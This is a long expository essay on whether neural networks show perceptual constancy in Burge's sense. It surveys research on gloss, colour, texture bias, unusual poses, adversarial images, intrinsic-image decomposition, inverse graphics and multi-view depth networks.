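A glossy surface reflects some light like a mirror, producing highlights that depend on the surface's shape and the lighting as well as its reflectivity. Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021), in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, rendered 10,000 images of bumpy surfaces, some glossy and some matte, under six kinds of natural lighting. They trained ten networks to summarise each image in ten numbers and to predict its pixels. The networks received no labels and no information about which images showed the same surface.

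Glossy and matte surfaces nevertheless ended up in different regions of the ten-number code. A simple classifier could tell them apart with 99.3 per cent accuracy, almost the same as for networks trained on the labels "high gloss" and "low gloss". The classifier needed labels to find the boundary, so its accuracy alone does not show that the network used the information about gloss. A further experiment showed that it did. When Storrs and colleagues moved a code across the boundary and had the network generate a new picture from it, 20 people saw the surface become shinier or duller as expected.

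The label-free networks also made mistakes like people's. A bumpier surface often looks glossier than a flatter one of the same material. In 20 sequences of images where only the depth of the bumps changed, the label-free networks predicted how people's judgements would shift, with a median R² of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect prediction). The label-trained networks scored −1.45, which is worse than predicting the average every time. Storrs and colleagues chose sequences on which the two types of network disagreed, so the test is good at deciding between them, but −1.45 is not typical of label-trained networks.

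Neander's asymmetry rule implies that these networks' code would be about pixels, not the distal property of gloss, however well it separates the surfaces. Unlike selection in the toad, training favoured any response to gloss as a means of predicting the image. Burge does not rely on function in this way, but he would also want to know why the state is about the surface and not about a pattern in the picture.

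The resemblance to human errors is weaker evidence than it seems, because mistakes about gloss are common and people share them. Morimoto and colleagues collected judgements of 3,888 rendered objects from 295 people, covering 36 shapes and 36 lighting environments. People moved a slider until a second object looked equally glossy. Their average settings correlated at only 0.52 with the true reflectance, but each person typically agreed closely with the others (0.86).

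A tiny network trained on these judgements predicted them with a correlation of 0.65. It slides a single filter, 15 pixels square, over the image and outputs the strongest response. The filter responds to a bright spot next to a diagonal streak, which is what many highlights look like. A much larger network was trained on true reflectances and many extra images. Its outputs had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true reflectances but below 0.5 with people's judgements. The tiny network also predicted that rotating highlights out of place makes objects look less glossy.

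Morimoto and colleagues do not think that people judge gloss with one filter, and networks with three layers matched people better. But the single filter shares many human errors even though it does nothing to separate the surface from the lighting, so sharing those errors does not show that a network has constancy. Evidence of constancy has to come from the second condition, in which different surfaces produce the same patch.

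### Questions in words and lightness illusions

Researchers can ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, what colour something is. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 155 such models questions about photographs, videos and classic psychological images. The models averaged 59 per cent accuracy on colour constancy, with large differences between them. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with an increase in accuracy of about 10 percentage points, but size explained only a tenth of the variation. The best models tested were from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which far stronger models have since replaced.

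Even a perfect score would be hard to interpret. A model that answers "white" about a wall in orange light may have allowed for the light, or it may have learned from text that walls are usually white. Sun and colleagues similarly ask whether the models have genuine invariance or only reflect what their training data covered. A better test would pair an unfamiliar object with a differently coloured one that, under different lighting, sends the same light to the camera.

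Lightness illusions can be used to test networks without words. In Edward Adelson's picture of a chequerboard with a shadow across it, a light square inside the shadow has the same luminance as a dark square outside it, but looks much lighter. *MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) provides images for testing networks on this illusion. A researcher attaches a small decoder to a trained network and uses simple grey shapes to train the decoder to report the shade at the tip of an arrow. The researcher then tests it on images where the arrow points to each of the two squares in turn. Biscione and colleagues ran nine of their 30 experiments on 15 networks, but did not run this one. They report that other studies of illusions in networks have found both similarities to people and differences from them.

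If the decoder gave a higher value for the square in the shadow, its output would match the board in the picture rather than the pixels. That would look like constancy, but the square in the shadow also has darker neighbours, so a network that only compared each square with its neighbours could give the same result. To rule this out, an experimenter could vary the square's shade and the shadow's depth separately and check whether the decoder's output follows the square's shade.

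## Texture, viewpoint and adversarial images: what vision models respond to

Networks can learn constancy when their task is to estimate the colour or reflectance of a surface. Most vision models instead learn to name the objects in photographs. They do this very well, but in many documented cases a model gives the wrong name because it responds to something in the picture that people ignore. Such an error bears on Burge's threshold only if it shows that the model cannot separate a property of a thing from the conditions in which it was photographed. Many of the best-known errors do not show this, although some critics conclude from such cases that the models respond only to images and not to things.

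### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. They showed them to people and to convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over an image. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 categories. When people named either of the two objects, they chose the one with the matching shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so only 22.1 per cent of the time and otherwise chose the one with the matching texture.

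Training explains much of this reliance on texture, because many ImageNet photographs can be classified without using overall shape. A network that could use only patches nine pixels square, far too small to contain an object's outline, still had the right answer among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of the photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs redone in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, the share of the network's choices that followed shape rose to 81 per cent.

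This result is compatible with the network responding to the world and not just to the image. The wrinkles in an elephant's skin are as much a distal property as the elephant's shape, and Burge counts texture among the things that perception attributes. An outline in a picture is closer to the proximal stimulation, because the same cat has different outlines from the front and the side. A network could therefore answer "cat" every time by matching flat outlines, without any shape constancy, while another could answer "elephant" every time because it had correctly recovered a surface's texture. The test measures which kind of evidence a model uses to choose a category, and neither kind requires constancy.

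### How much of the texture bias remains

Later work has also weakened the result itself. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the elephant skin also covered the background, which made the networks more likely to respond to texture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

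Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. When they smoothed away texture but kept the edges, ResNet-50 retained 80 per cent of its accuracy and people retained 98. When they cut each photograph into 36 squares and shuffled them, which breaks up the shapes of an object's parts, the network retained 28 per cent and people 76. The network therefore depended less on texture than on small pieces of shape. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, came close to people on both tests, at 95 and 76 per cent.

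Networks may still be less sensitive than people to how an object's parts fit together. Biscione and colleagues describe silhouettes and line drawings in which the top part of an object faces the wrong way while most of the local detail stays the same. People recognise far fewer of these objects, but the change typically makes little difference to networks. This lack of errors suggests that the networks are not using the overall shape.

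The score from the elephant-skin test also fails to show how much a model recognises, because it is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that correctly identifies 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80 and 20 per cent. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) report in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that the score also changes when experimenters mask the texture around the object.

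Kim and colleagues made separate pictures for shape and texture and measured how highly a model ranked the right label among all its possible answers. ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on these pictures, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the original ones. Versions of CLIP favoured shape, as did versions of DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabelled images. The new measure also has a weakness, because the shape pictures show things like clocks and the texture pictures show things like strawberries, and the balance depends partly on how easy these things are to recognise.

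Vision-language models favour shape less than people do but more than the early networks did. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) report that such models chose the shape in 53 to 74 per cent of the original conflict pictures when they had to pick from a list. Rewording the question could lower the figure to 49 per cent or raise it to 72. The visual part of such a model therefore passes on information about both shape and texture, not all of which shows up in a single answer.

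Prompting cannot always make a model follow a particular cue. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on seven other conflicts between cues. In one, they combined the coarse pattern of light and dark from one picture with the fine detail of another. People named the object in the coarse pattern 80 per cent of the time, while the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 did so 44 per cent of the time. Asking about the coarse pattern raised the model's figure only to 57 per cent. By contrast, models asked to read text printed over a picture did so almost perfectly. Several of the cues for which prompting helped little were hard to find in the signals that reach the language part of the model, so those signals may largely lack the information.

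*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that ordinary image classifiers still relied mainly on texture, and that guidance from language during training shifted them towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that networks trained to generate images also rely much more on shape. Texture bias results from particular kinds of training, so it cannot show that neural networks in general are confined to surface patterns.

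### Familiar objects in strange poses

Changes of viewpoint test shape constancy more directly, because a bus keeps its shape when it tips over. In 2019 Michael Alcorn and colleagues rendered three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects from many angles. A network that recognised the objects in their usual positions misclassified them in 97 per cent of all the poses. As a school bus turned, the network's label changed to garbage truck, punching bag and snowplough. Rotating an object by about ten degrees sometimes changed the label.

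These errors show that the network's category answers depended heavily on viewpoint. The experiment did not test whether the network also misjudged the bus's shape, so the errors do not establish that it lacked shape constancy. A person can see the shape of an overturned machine without recognising what it is, and on Burge's view vision alone does not attribute *bus* or *car*. A more direct test would show a model an unfamiliar solid from one side and ask which of two solids, seen from another side, has the same shape. The wrong choice should have the same outline as the solid in the first picture.

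In 2024 Netta Ollikka, Stéphane Deny and colleagues compared how well people and newer models recognize objects in unusual poses. People did very well when they had enough time. Most of the models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, did not, but the poses barely affected Gemini 1.5. When the pictures appeared only briefly, people's accuracy fell to about the level of the ordinary image networks.

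Human shape constancy also takes time, as Leibowitz and Bourne showed with tilted discs. An image network that passes each picture through its layers once may leave out whatever processing people do in the extra time. But even people who had only a glimpse made different mistakes from the networks, so the networks were not simply doing what hurried people do. Gemini's result also shows that not all vision models recognize odd poses poorly.

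### Changes too small to notice

A real bus can end up in an odd pose, whereas an adversarial image is an ordinary picture with a small, calculated change that alters a model's answer. If *x* stands for the picture's pixel values and *d* for the change, every number in *d* stays below a strict limit, perhaps a few steps on a scale of 256. The pictures *x* and *x* + *d* look the same to people, but the model gives different answers to them.

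Such changes can work because a network computes weighted sums of many numbers. A typical input has about 150,000 pixel values. Changing one slightly has almost no effect, but if most of the changes push a weighted sum in the same direction, the total can change a lot.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that a network fooled by an adversarial image can be responding to patterns useful for classifying ordinary photographs, rather than to meaningless noise. They altered small photographs in ten categories so that a network assigned each one to another category, then labelled each picture with the network's answer. A picture that looked to people like a dog might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network only on these pictures, whose labels would all seem wrong to a person. It classified 63 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, although guessing would give 10 per cent.

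In a stricter version, they gave all the images in a category, such as dogs, the same false label. A network that learned from the visible dogs would then have given that label to dogs in ordinary photographs. But the new network was still right 44 per cent of the time, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict what they show.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether such patterns are artefacts of the way networks process images or real patterns that people cannot see. The difference is not always sharp. When an ambulance passes, its siren seems to drop in pitch. This artefact misleads anyone who thinks the siren itself has changed, but someone who understands the effect can use it to work out the ambulance's speed. A pattern that is a poor guide to one property could likewise be a good guide to another.

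The source of the patterns matters for Burge's question. If they reflect the fine structure of fur, they carry information about a distal property, though an unfamiliar one. If they come from a type of camera or from file compression, they belong to the conditions in which the picture was taken. Ilyas's experiment cannot show which is true, because the training and test photographs came from the same collection. Researchers could photograph the same animals with different cameras, in different light and at different distances, and check which patterns survive. Surviving these changes would not be enough for constancy, but a pattern could hardly be part of constancy without it.

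Such changes can also affect people's judgments. In a 2023 study by Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues, people saw two copies of a picture that had been altered to make networks give different answers. When asked, for instance, which copy looked more like a cat, they chose the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, although the picture showed something else. The effect was small and people would not have misnamed the object, so they still differ greatly from networks.

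### Asking models about constancy

ConstancyBench, on which Sun and colleagues compared 155 vision-language models, tests constancy directly. The models averaged 72 per cent on shape, 59 on colour and 58 on size. Models ten times larger scored about 12 percentage points higher overall. Model size was most strongly related to performance on size constancy, where it accounted for 31 per cent of the variation. Sun and colleagues also suggest that performance on size constancy rises steeply at around 10 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights in a network), but the straight line they fitted to the results cannot show a threshold.

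The paper interprets the models' higher scores on shape as a sign that shape constancy emerges first. But its own analysis found that the shape questions were the easiest, and the models might have done better on colour if the colour questions had been easier.

The account of the test is also inconsistent, giving the number of questions as 236 in some places and 253 in others. The individual scores fit a total of 236, made up of 50 questions on colour, 30 on shape and 156 on size. The main text puts GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro above 90 per cent, but in the full results they score 84 and 79, and only OpenAI's o1 exceeds 90.

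The form of the questions is a more serious problem. One shows a bridge by day and by night and asks whether its actual colour has changed. The correct answer is "No", as it is for the other colour examples that Sun and colleagues print. A model could get all of these right by always answering "No", or by relying on background knowledge, such as that bridges are not usually repainted between day and night. The results give some reason to suspect this, since the smallest version of Qwen2-VL scored 90 per cent on colour and the largest 76, although the largest was much better on shape and size.

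In *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to name colour patches rendered under five lights. These three gave a patch the same name across lights in 80 to 85 per cent of cases. A small Qwen model scored 78 per cent, partly because it called nearly every warm-coloured patch brown. When Yue and colleagues counted only patches that a model had named correctly in neutral light, seven of the eight models tied at 73 per cent, but that figure rests on only two or three patches per model. A patch from a colour chart also offers little evidence about the lighting, so the task gives a model little chance to show constancy.

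The best recent test uses matching instead of naming. For *AppCon-Bench*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) rendered objects in 135 materials that varied in how rough and how metallic they were. A model or a person saw one object and chose which of two others was made of the same material. The two choices had the same shape and lighting as each other, but differed from the first object in either shape or lighting.

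| | People | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 80.2% | 77.0% |
| New lighting | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| New shape | 83.1% | 74.1% |

Qwen3.8-27B did best of the 12 models tested on this task, where guessing would give 50 per cent. All 12 have weights that anyone can download, and the test did not include the strongest commercial models. Qwen3.8-27B did slightly better than people when the light changed and clearly worse when the shape changed. It also had trouble with many of the trials that people found hard.

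This is good evidence that a general model can match materials across changes in lighting. But the model might have succeeded just by choosing the nearest match, as the bees might have in the early experiments.

### Which errors count against constancy

People also make mistakes about colour, size and gloss, and their constancy mechanisms cause some of these mistakes. A model that reported the two squares in Adelson's shadowed chequerboard as equal would be right about their luminance, but its answer would be evidence that it lacks lightness constancy.

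A test of colour illusions can count colour constancy as an error. In *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024) tinted photographs so strongly that a player's red uniform no longer contained any red pixels. People still called the uniform red. The test counts that answer as a deception, although the uniform itself was red and people were wrong only about the pixels. Several vision-language models sometimes gave the human answer and sometimes gave one that matched neither people's answer nor the pixels. Even a model that answers "red" might be relying on what it has learned about the usual colours of uniforms rather than correcting for the tint.

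A vision model can also answer from memory in a way that looks like perception. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on classic illusions, such as two equal circles that look unequal because of the circles around them, and on altered versions in which the two targets differed enough for people to notice. GPT-5 was right about 91.7 per cent of the classic pictures but only 4.5 per cent of the altered ones. It apparently recognised the illusion and gave the textbook answer.

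Without the surrounding patterns that cause the illusion, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 96.6 to 52.2 per cent when the targets changed, about half the 87-point drop with those patterns. Recall explains much of the failure but probably not all of it, because the model also missed many differences when there was no famous illusion to recall. The Qwen models' failures seemed to come from limited vision, and Claude Opus 4.1's from competition between recall and what the picture showed. All these models are now old, but the method would work on newer ones. Answers that come from recall, whether right or wrong, are not evidence about constancy.

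An error counts against constancy when the model's answer follows the stimulation even though the scene contains enough evidence to correct it. An example is calling a white cup grey when the rest of the picture shows that the cup is in shade. Other errors presuppose constancy, because the model is right when an object's surroundings are reliable and wrong by a predictable amount when they are misleading. The network that misnamed an object pasted into a room with different lighting came close to this second pattern.

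In Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues' experiment, people and Qwen3.8-27B both tended to judge the same material glossier in a machine shop than in a small cathedral. This shared error is weak evidence that they use the same mechanism, because a single filter that responds to highlights can reproduce many human errors about gloss.

Adversarial errors do not fit either description. The altered pixels do not correspond to a change in lighting, distance or slant, so the error does not come from mistaking a viewing condition for a property of the object. The alterations are also far outside the conditions in which the network was trained. Pressing on an eye makes the world seem to jump, but this does not show that people cannot see stable directions. An adversarial error likewise shows how to disturb a mechanism without showing what the mechanism normally does.

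This defence is limited because human illusions usually reveal a principle about scenes, such as that light comes from above, and a network's errors may not. Ilyas's result suggests that one principle explains both a network's successes and its adversarial errors, but that principle may be only that certain pixel patterns go with certain labels. Burge would call a state that followed such a principle registration, however often it led to the right name. To find out whether a model's states follow surfaces or only patterns that go with labels, researchers have to examine the states as well as the answers, since good answers about objects are a poor guide. In *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025), Tangtartharakul and Storrs gave three leading models 51 tests that doctors and psychologists use on human vision. The models recognised objects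 well but failed at simpler visual tasks to a degree that would count as a clinical deficit in a person.

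## Machines that recover surfaces, light and depth from images

Given a photograph, some computer vision systems return a map of the reflectance, lighting or distance at every point instead of naming the objects in it. They come closer than image classifiers to Burge's description of a perceptual system, because they start from an image that many scenes could have produced and output values for distal properties.

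### Splitting a picture into surface and light

In *Recovering Intrinsic Scene Characteristics from Images*, Barrow and Tenenbaum (1978) argued that any visual system, animal or machine, should begin by recovering what they named intrinsic images. An intrinsic image has the same layout as the original image, but its points give the values of a single property of the scene, such as reflectance, distance or illumination. They took the human perceptual constancies as evidence that such recovery was possible.

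For a matte surface under a single lamp, the intensity L at a point in the image is

L = I × R × cos i

where I is the strength of the light, R is the reflectance and i is the angle at which the light strikes the surface. Later researchers usually combine I and cos i into one quantity, shading, so that a pixel's value is reflectance times shading. A value of 0.2 may come from a pale surface with a reflectance of 0.8 and shading of 0.25, or from a darker one with a reflectance of 0.4 and shading of 0.5.

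Barrow and Tenenbaum thought that choosing among the scenes that could have produced an image required assumptions about the world. Like Land and McCann in their retinex theory, they assumed that reflectance changes sharply and illumination smoothly. They suggest looking at a painted wall whose brightness fades across its width. The wall's straight edge suggests that it is flat, so the fading must come from the light. Through a narrow tube that hides the edge, it is hard to tell a flat wall in fading light from a curved one. They also expected false assumptions to produce illusions, as in the Ames room.

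Early programs applied such assumptions directly. The method in *Recovering Shading from Color Images* detects changes in reflectance from steep changes in the logarithm of luminance. The logarithm turns the product of reflectance and shading into a sum, so doubling the reflectance produces the same size step in dim light (where luminance rises from 0.1 to 0.2) as in bright light (from 0.3 to 0.6).

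Current systems learn their assumptions from examples, many of them computer-generated scenes with known reflectances. They also handle more kinds of scene than earlier ones. According to *Clair Obscur* (2025), classical models assumed matte surfaces and grey shading, while recent ones allow coloured shading, and some add a separate layer for highlights and light sources.

In *Albedo Drift* (albedo is another word for reflectance), Woo (2026) compared several of these systems. The table shows results for two of the learned models, a simple retinex-style program that compares each point with its surroundings, and a baseline that returns the photograph unchanged.

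| | Disagreement with people | Error on lab objects | Error on rendered rooms | Lighting change kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph unchanged | 0.405 | 0.0598 | 0.0393 | 1.00 |
| Retinex-style program | 0.450 | 0.2139 | 0.0609 | 0.33 |
| C&A v2 | 0.217 | 0.0141 | 0.0126 | 0.20 |
| Marigold-IID | 0.215 | 0.0059 | 0.0124 | 0.44 |

The first column measures disagreement with people's judgements about which of two points in a photograph has the darker surface. The next two give the mean squared difference from the true reflectance. In the rendered rooms, the square root of this error is roughly 11 percentage points of reflectance for the learned models and 20 for the raw photograph. The last column shows how much of the photographs' variation remains in the reflectance map when the light changes position in 30 real scenes. A perfect map would score 0. C&A v2 learned partly from the same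 collection of scenes, which may make its score misleadingly good.

The two learned models match human judgments equally well, but one model's surface estimates change twice as much when the lighting changes. Standard tests don't detect this difference because they score each photograph under only one light.

The tests also leave out the anchoring problem, because the error measure first multiplies each map by the factor that brings it closest to the true values. A system could therefore score perfectly without determining whether a cup is white or grey, as long as it found how much lighter the cup is than the table.

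### Steady but wrong

Training a system to give the same reflectance map under every light can make it worse at distinguishing surfaces, even though reflectance itself does not change with the light. Woo trained C&A v2 this way, adding only a penalty for straying from the original maps. In one version, the share of lighting change in its maps fell from 0.20 to 0.047, but their contrast fell from half of the photograph's to a tenth, and the error on the rendered rooms rose from 0.0126 to 0.0327. The network had achieved stability largely by making everything a similar shade, but constancy also requires distinguishing surfaces with different reflectances.

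Woo also divided each model's error into a part that changed with the light and a part that stayed the same. For the published models, the changing part was only 3 to 16 per cent of the error in the rendered rooms and 6 to 28 per cent on the lab objects, so most of the error was the same under all the lights tested. In Burge's terms this is compatible with constancy, since someone can represent a surface as the same shade in sun and shadow and be wrong about the shade both times. But it does mean that a system's steady estimates are little evidence that it has the right value.

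### Finding a scene that would produce the picture

Computer graphics turns a description of a scene into an image. Inverse graphics tries to recover a description that would produce a given image. *Thinking in Blender* (2026) traces the idea to Lawrence Roberts's 1963 work on scenes of simple blocks. It tests whether vision-language models can recover such a description by writing a program for a three-dimensional scene, checking the result against the image and revising the program.

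The older method, analysis by synthesis, uses a similar loop. A program guesses the shapes, surfaces and lights, renders an image from them, compares it with the real one and adjusts the guess. It also needs a prior, because several scenes may render the same image. Chandra and colleagues used this approach to model coloured erasers. Their model moves at random through possible scenes and spends most of its time among the probable ones. Such searches can take seconds or minutes, whereas people and monkeys take in a lot about a face or a scene within about 150 milliseconds.

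Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*, trained a network to do the same job in one pass. They began with a graphics program that picks a three-dimensional face shape, a skin texture, a pose and a direction of light, calculates the orientation and reflectance of each visible patch of skin, and renders an image. Because the program produces the correct answers along with each image, it can supply unlimited training examples. The network learned to recover the shape, texture, pose and light from the image. Its answers were at least as good as those of a search that needed hundreds of steps.

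Burge denies that a visual system has to represent the possible scenes among which it selects, so the difference between the two methods matters for his argument. A search program goes through candidate scenes one by one, but the trained network does not, because training has built the regularities of faces and lighting into its weights, where they can work as formation principles.

#### The comparison with monkeys

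Monkeys have a series of brain areas that respond to faces. Winrich Freiwald and Doris Tsao recorded from three stages of this series while monkeys looked at 175 photographs of 25 people, each in seven poses. Cells at the first stage responded mainly to the pose. Cells at the second responded similarly to a face turned left and the same face turned right. Cells at the third responded to who the person was, whatever the pose.

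Yildirim and colleagues measured how strongly each of these three patterns appeared at each stage of the brain and in three layers of their network. The brain's figures and the network's correlated at 0.96, compared with 0.36 for a network trained to recognise people from millions of labelled photographs. At the first stage in the brain, maps of reflectance and surface orientation best explained the cells' responses, better than the pixels of the photograph or of the face cut out from it.

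The figure of 0.96 is less impressive than it looks because it compares only nine numbers, for three patterns at three stages. The match also depended on a preliminary step that cut the face out of its background. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* reports that ordinary networks can develop the left-right pattern too. The first stage is probably better evidence, because *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing* found that ordinary networks fail to account for it. *Evidence for efficient inverse graphics in the human brain* (Calbick, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) has since extended the comparison to recordings from people.

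The network also reproduces the hollow-face illusion. A mask seen from the inside looks like an ordinary face that sticks out, though somewhat flatter, and light from above seems to come from below. One false assumption about shape produces linked errors about depth and light, which suggests that the errors belong to a single inaccurate estimate.

### Depth that nobody asked for

The face network estimates shape and lighting because its training required it to. Other networks seem to learn to represent such properties while being trained for a different task. To check for this, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a property such as depth from a network's internal activity, while keeping the network fixed.

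In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) probed Stable Diffusion, which turns a text prompt into a picture by removing noise in steps. The version they studied had been given no information about depth. Their probe could only add up weighted signals, so it could do little computing of its own. They trained it on 246 generated pictures and tested it on another 371, using depth estimates from a separate program, MiDaS, as the correct answers. The average error was 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 when they probed a copy of the network with random weights. The probe could recover the layout by the fifth of 15 steps, when the picture still looked like noise. MiDaS could not recover it from the picture itself until step 11.

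In 2023 Anand Bhattad and colleagues showed that another image generator, StyleGAN, would output a map of depth, surface orientation or reflectance instead of a picture if they added a fixed change to its internal code. In 2024 Mohamed El Banani and colleagues found that probes could read depth and surface orientation from several models trained without such labels, including DINOv2. They also found that the models' features were much less consistent when the viewpoint changed a lot.

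A successful probe shows only that a network contains information about depth. That information might have no effect on anything the network produces.

Chen and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal activity while keeping the prompt and the starting noise the same. They chose a new depth map in which the foreground object had moved, adjusted the activity until the probe decoded that map from it, and then let the network finish the picture. The depth in the finished pictures differed from the chosen map by 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the baseline, so the internal state helps determine the layout of the picture.

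It is still odd to call this internal state accurate or inaccurate. When Stable Diffusion draws a car in a street, there is no car whose distance it could get wrong. If the finished picture does not match the internal layout, we could just as well call the picture wrong as the layout. The state is more like a plan than a percept. On Burge's account, a perception picks out a particular thing through a causal link to it, and here there is no such thing to pick out. But generative networks can also be adapted to real scenes. *VG3R* (2026) adapts a network that had learned to generate videos so that it takes in a video and outputs depth and camera positions.

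### Geometry from several views

The most capable systems of this kind take one or more photographs and return the distance to every visible point and the position of each camera. Older programs first found matching points, then calculated the camera positions, and finally refined the result. *Any3R* (2026) describes how the network DUSt3R replaced these stages for pairs of images, and how VGGT and its successors extended the method.

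In *VGGT-Ω*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained such a network on about four million scenes and video sequences with known depth and camera positions, and on 18 million unlabelled videos. One common measure accepts a depth estimate if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, so for a point 10 metres away, anything from 8 to 12.5 metres counts as correct. On Sintel, a set of difficult animated scenes, the network got 93.5 per cent of points right, compared with 74.1 per cent for an earlier method. Accuracy kept improving as they enlarged the network and the training set.

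Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested VGGT on something close to shape constancy. Each trial had three pictures, two of one object from different viewpoints and one of a different object, and the task was to find the odd one out. Many of the objects were meaningless shapes, so knowing their names could not help. VGGT had learned to output a confidence value for its depth estimates, and the researchers took the odd picture to be the one that gave the lowest confidence when paired with the others. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection 100, VGGT scored 83.0 and people 78.9, not a significant difference. DINOv2, which supplies VGGT's first layers, scored 28.5, though the researchers had to use a different method to get its answers. People also did worse on the trials where VGGT's confidence was lower.

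This is much better evidence than correctly naming objects in unusual poses, because the task requires matching an object's shape across different images. A stricter version would always give the odd object the same outline as one of the two views.

#### How the networks do it

Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, asked whether these networks use geometry or rely only on learned patterns in how scenes tend to look. A point in one photograph lies somewhere along a line of sight. That line of sight appears as a line in a second camera's photograph, and the matching point must lie on it. Probes recovered this relation from the inner layers of three networks, none of which had learned to output it. That alone is not very surprising, because the cameras' positions and lenses determine the relation,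 and the networks learn to work those out.

The interventions are more informative. In the middle layers of VGGT, certain attention heads (parts that control which patches of the images influence one another) link patches that show the same point in the scene. Switching off four such heads in a single layer badly damaged the camera estimates, while switching off heads in randomly chosen early or late layers had no significant effect. VGGT's camera estimates therefore depend on parts that match points between images, and this matching is the underdetermined step in seeing distance with two eyes.

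VGGT can also match parts of a scene that are hidden in one image. When researchers covered patches in one of two photographs, about half of the attention heads that had matched those patches still did so. In scenes of identical objects arranged in a circle, VGGT could use uneven lighting to tell the views apart, but it failed, like every other method, when the lighting was also symmetrical.

Like human vision, these networks rely on regularities that can fail. According to *Any3R*, its predecessors all assume a pinhole camera, in which light travels in straight lines through a single point. This assumption works like one of Burge's formation principles, and it does not hold for a fisheye lens.

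### Whether the accuracy belongs to the engineers

A depth map is a list of numbers that people read according to a convention. Some programs give larger numbers to more distant points, while MiDaS gives larger numbers to nearer ones. Without a convention, the numbers are neither right nor wrong about any distance, so their accuracy seems to derive from how people read them, as a caption's does.

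Outputting a distal property does not show that a system perceives, either. Barrow and Tenenbaum describe a laser rangefinder that measured the distance to each point of a scene directly, almost unaffected by shadows or surface colour. Its distance maps were far better than any that a program could produce from a photograph in 1978. But the rangefinder sends out its own light and hardly has to choose between possible scenes, so Burge could class what it does as registration with some calculation. VGGT, unlike the rangefinder, has a way of settling on one scene when the light fits many.

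A teleosemanticist can say that VGGT's internal states have accuracy conditions that do not depend on how people read its output, because training gave those states the function of tracking depth. But Wang and colleagues produced many of the training labels by running earlier programs, including VGGT itself, on about 40 million videos and keeping the 0.8 million with the most reliable results. If the earlier programs share a mistake, training will reward the new network for repeating it. To say that the network is then wrong about depth, rather than right about the labels, a teleosemanticist has to add that the engineers chose those labels because they usually match real depth. The standard of accuracy then comes partly from the engineers' purposes.

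By contrast, the engineers who built Stable Diffusion set no standard for depth, so its internal layout does not get one from them. It is unclear whether the layout has any other standard to meet.

A system that acted on its own estimates would be a stronger candidate. Wang and colleagues found that parts of their network that summarise a whole scene can improve models that control robots. An experimenter could increase a robot's internal estimate of how far away a cup is. If the robot then reached too far, drove too far and overstated the distance when asked, the natural explanation would be that a single wrong estimate caused all three errors, whatever units the engineers had chosen for the output.

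Burge could accept that explanation and still deny that the robot perceives the cup, if only a living individual can perceive. More accurate depth maps would not change his answer. Someone who drops that requirement has good reason to say that such a robot represents distance, since its estimate would go beyond the stimulation, guide its actions and explain its mistakes.

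## Whether a system without perception can represent the world

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Most leading models now take images too, but one trained only on text has never received light from a cup. If representation begins with perceptual constancy, such a model might seem to represent nothing, however well it answers questions. Whether Burge's view implies this depends on which of four claims he makes:

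1. Perception requires constancy.
2. Perception was the first form of representation to evolve.
3. Every individual that represents anything can perceive.
4. Thought about physical things depends on perception somewhere.

Burge holds, mostly as a conjecture, that perception requires constancy. The catalogue description of *Perception* calls perception the "first form of representational mind to emerge in evolution". This is a claim about history, and it leaves open whether a system without perception could represent the world.

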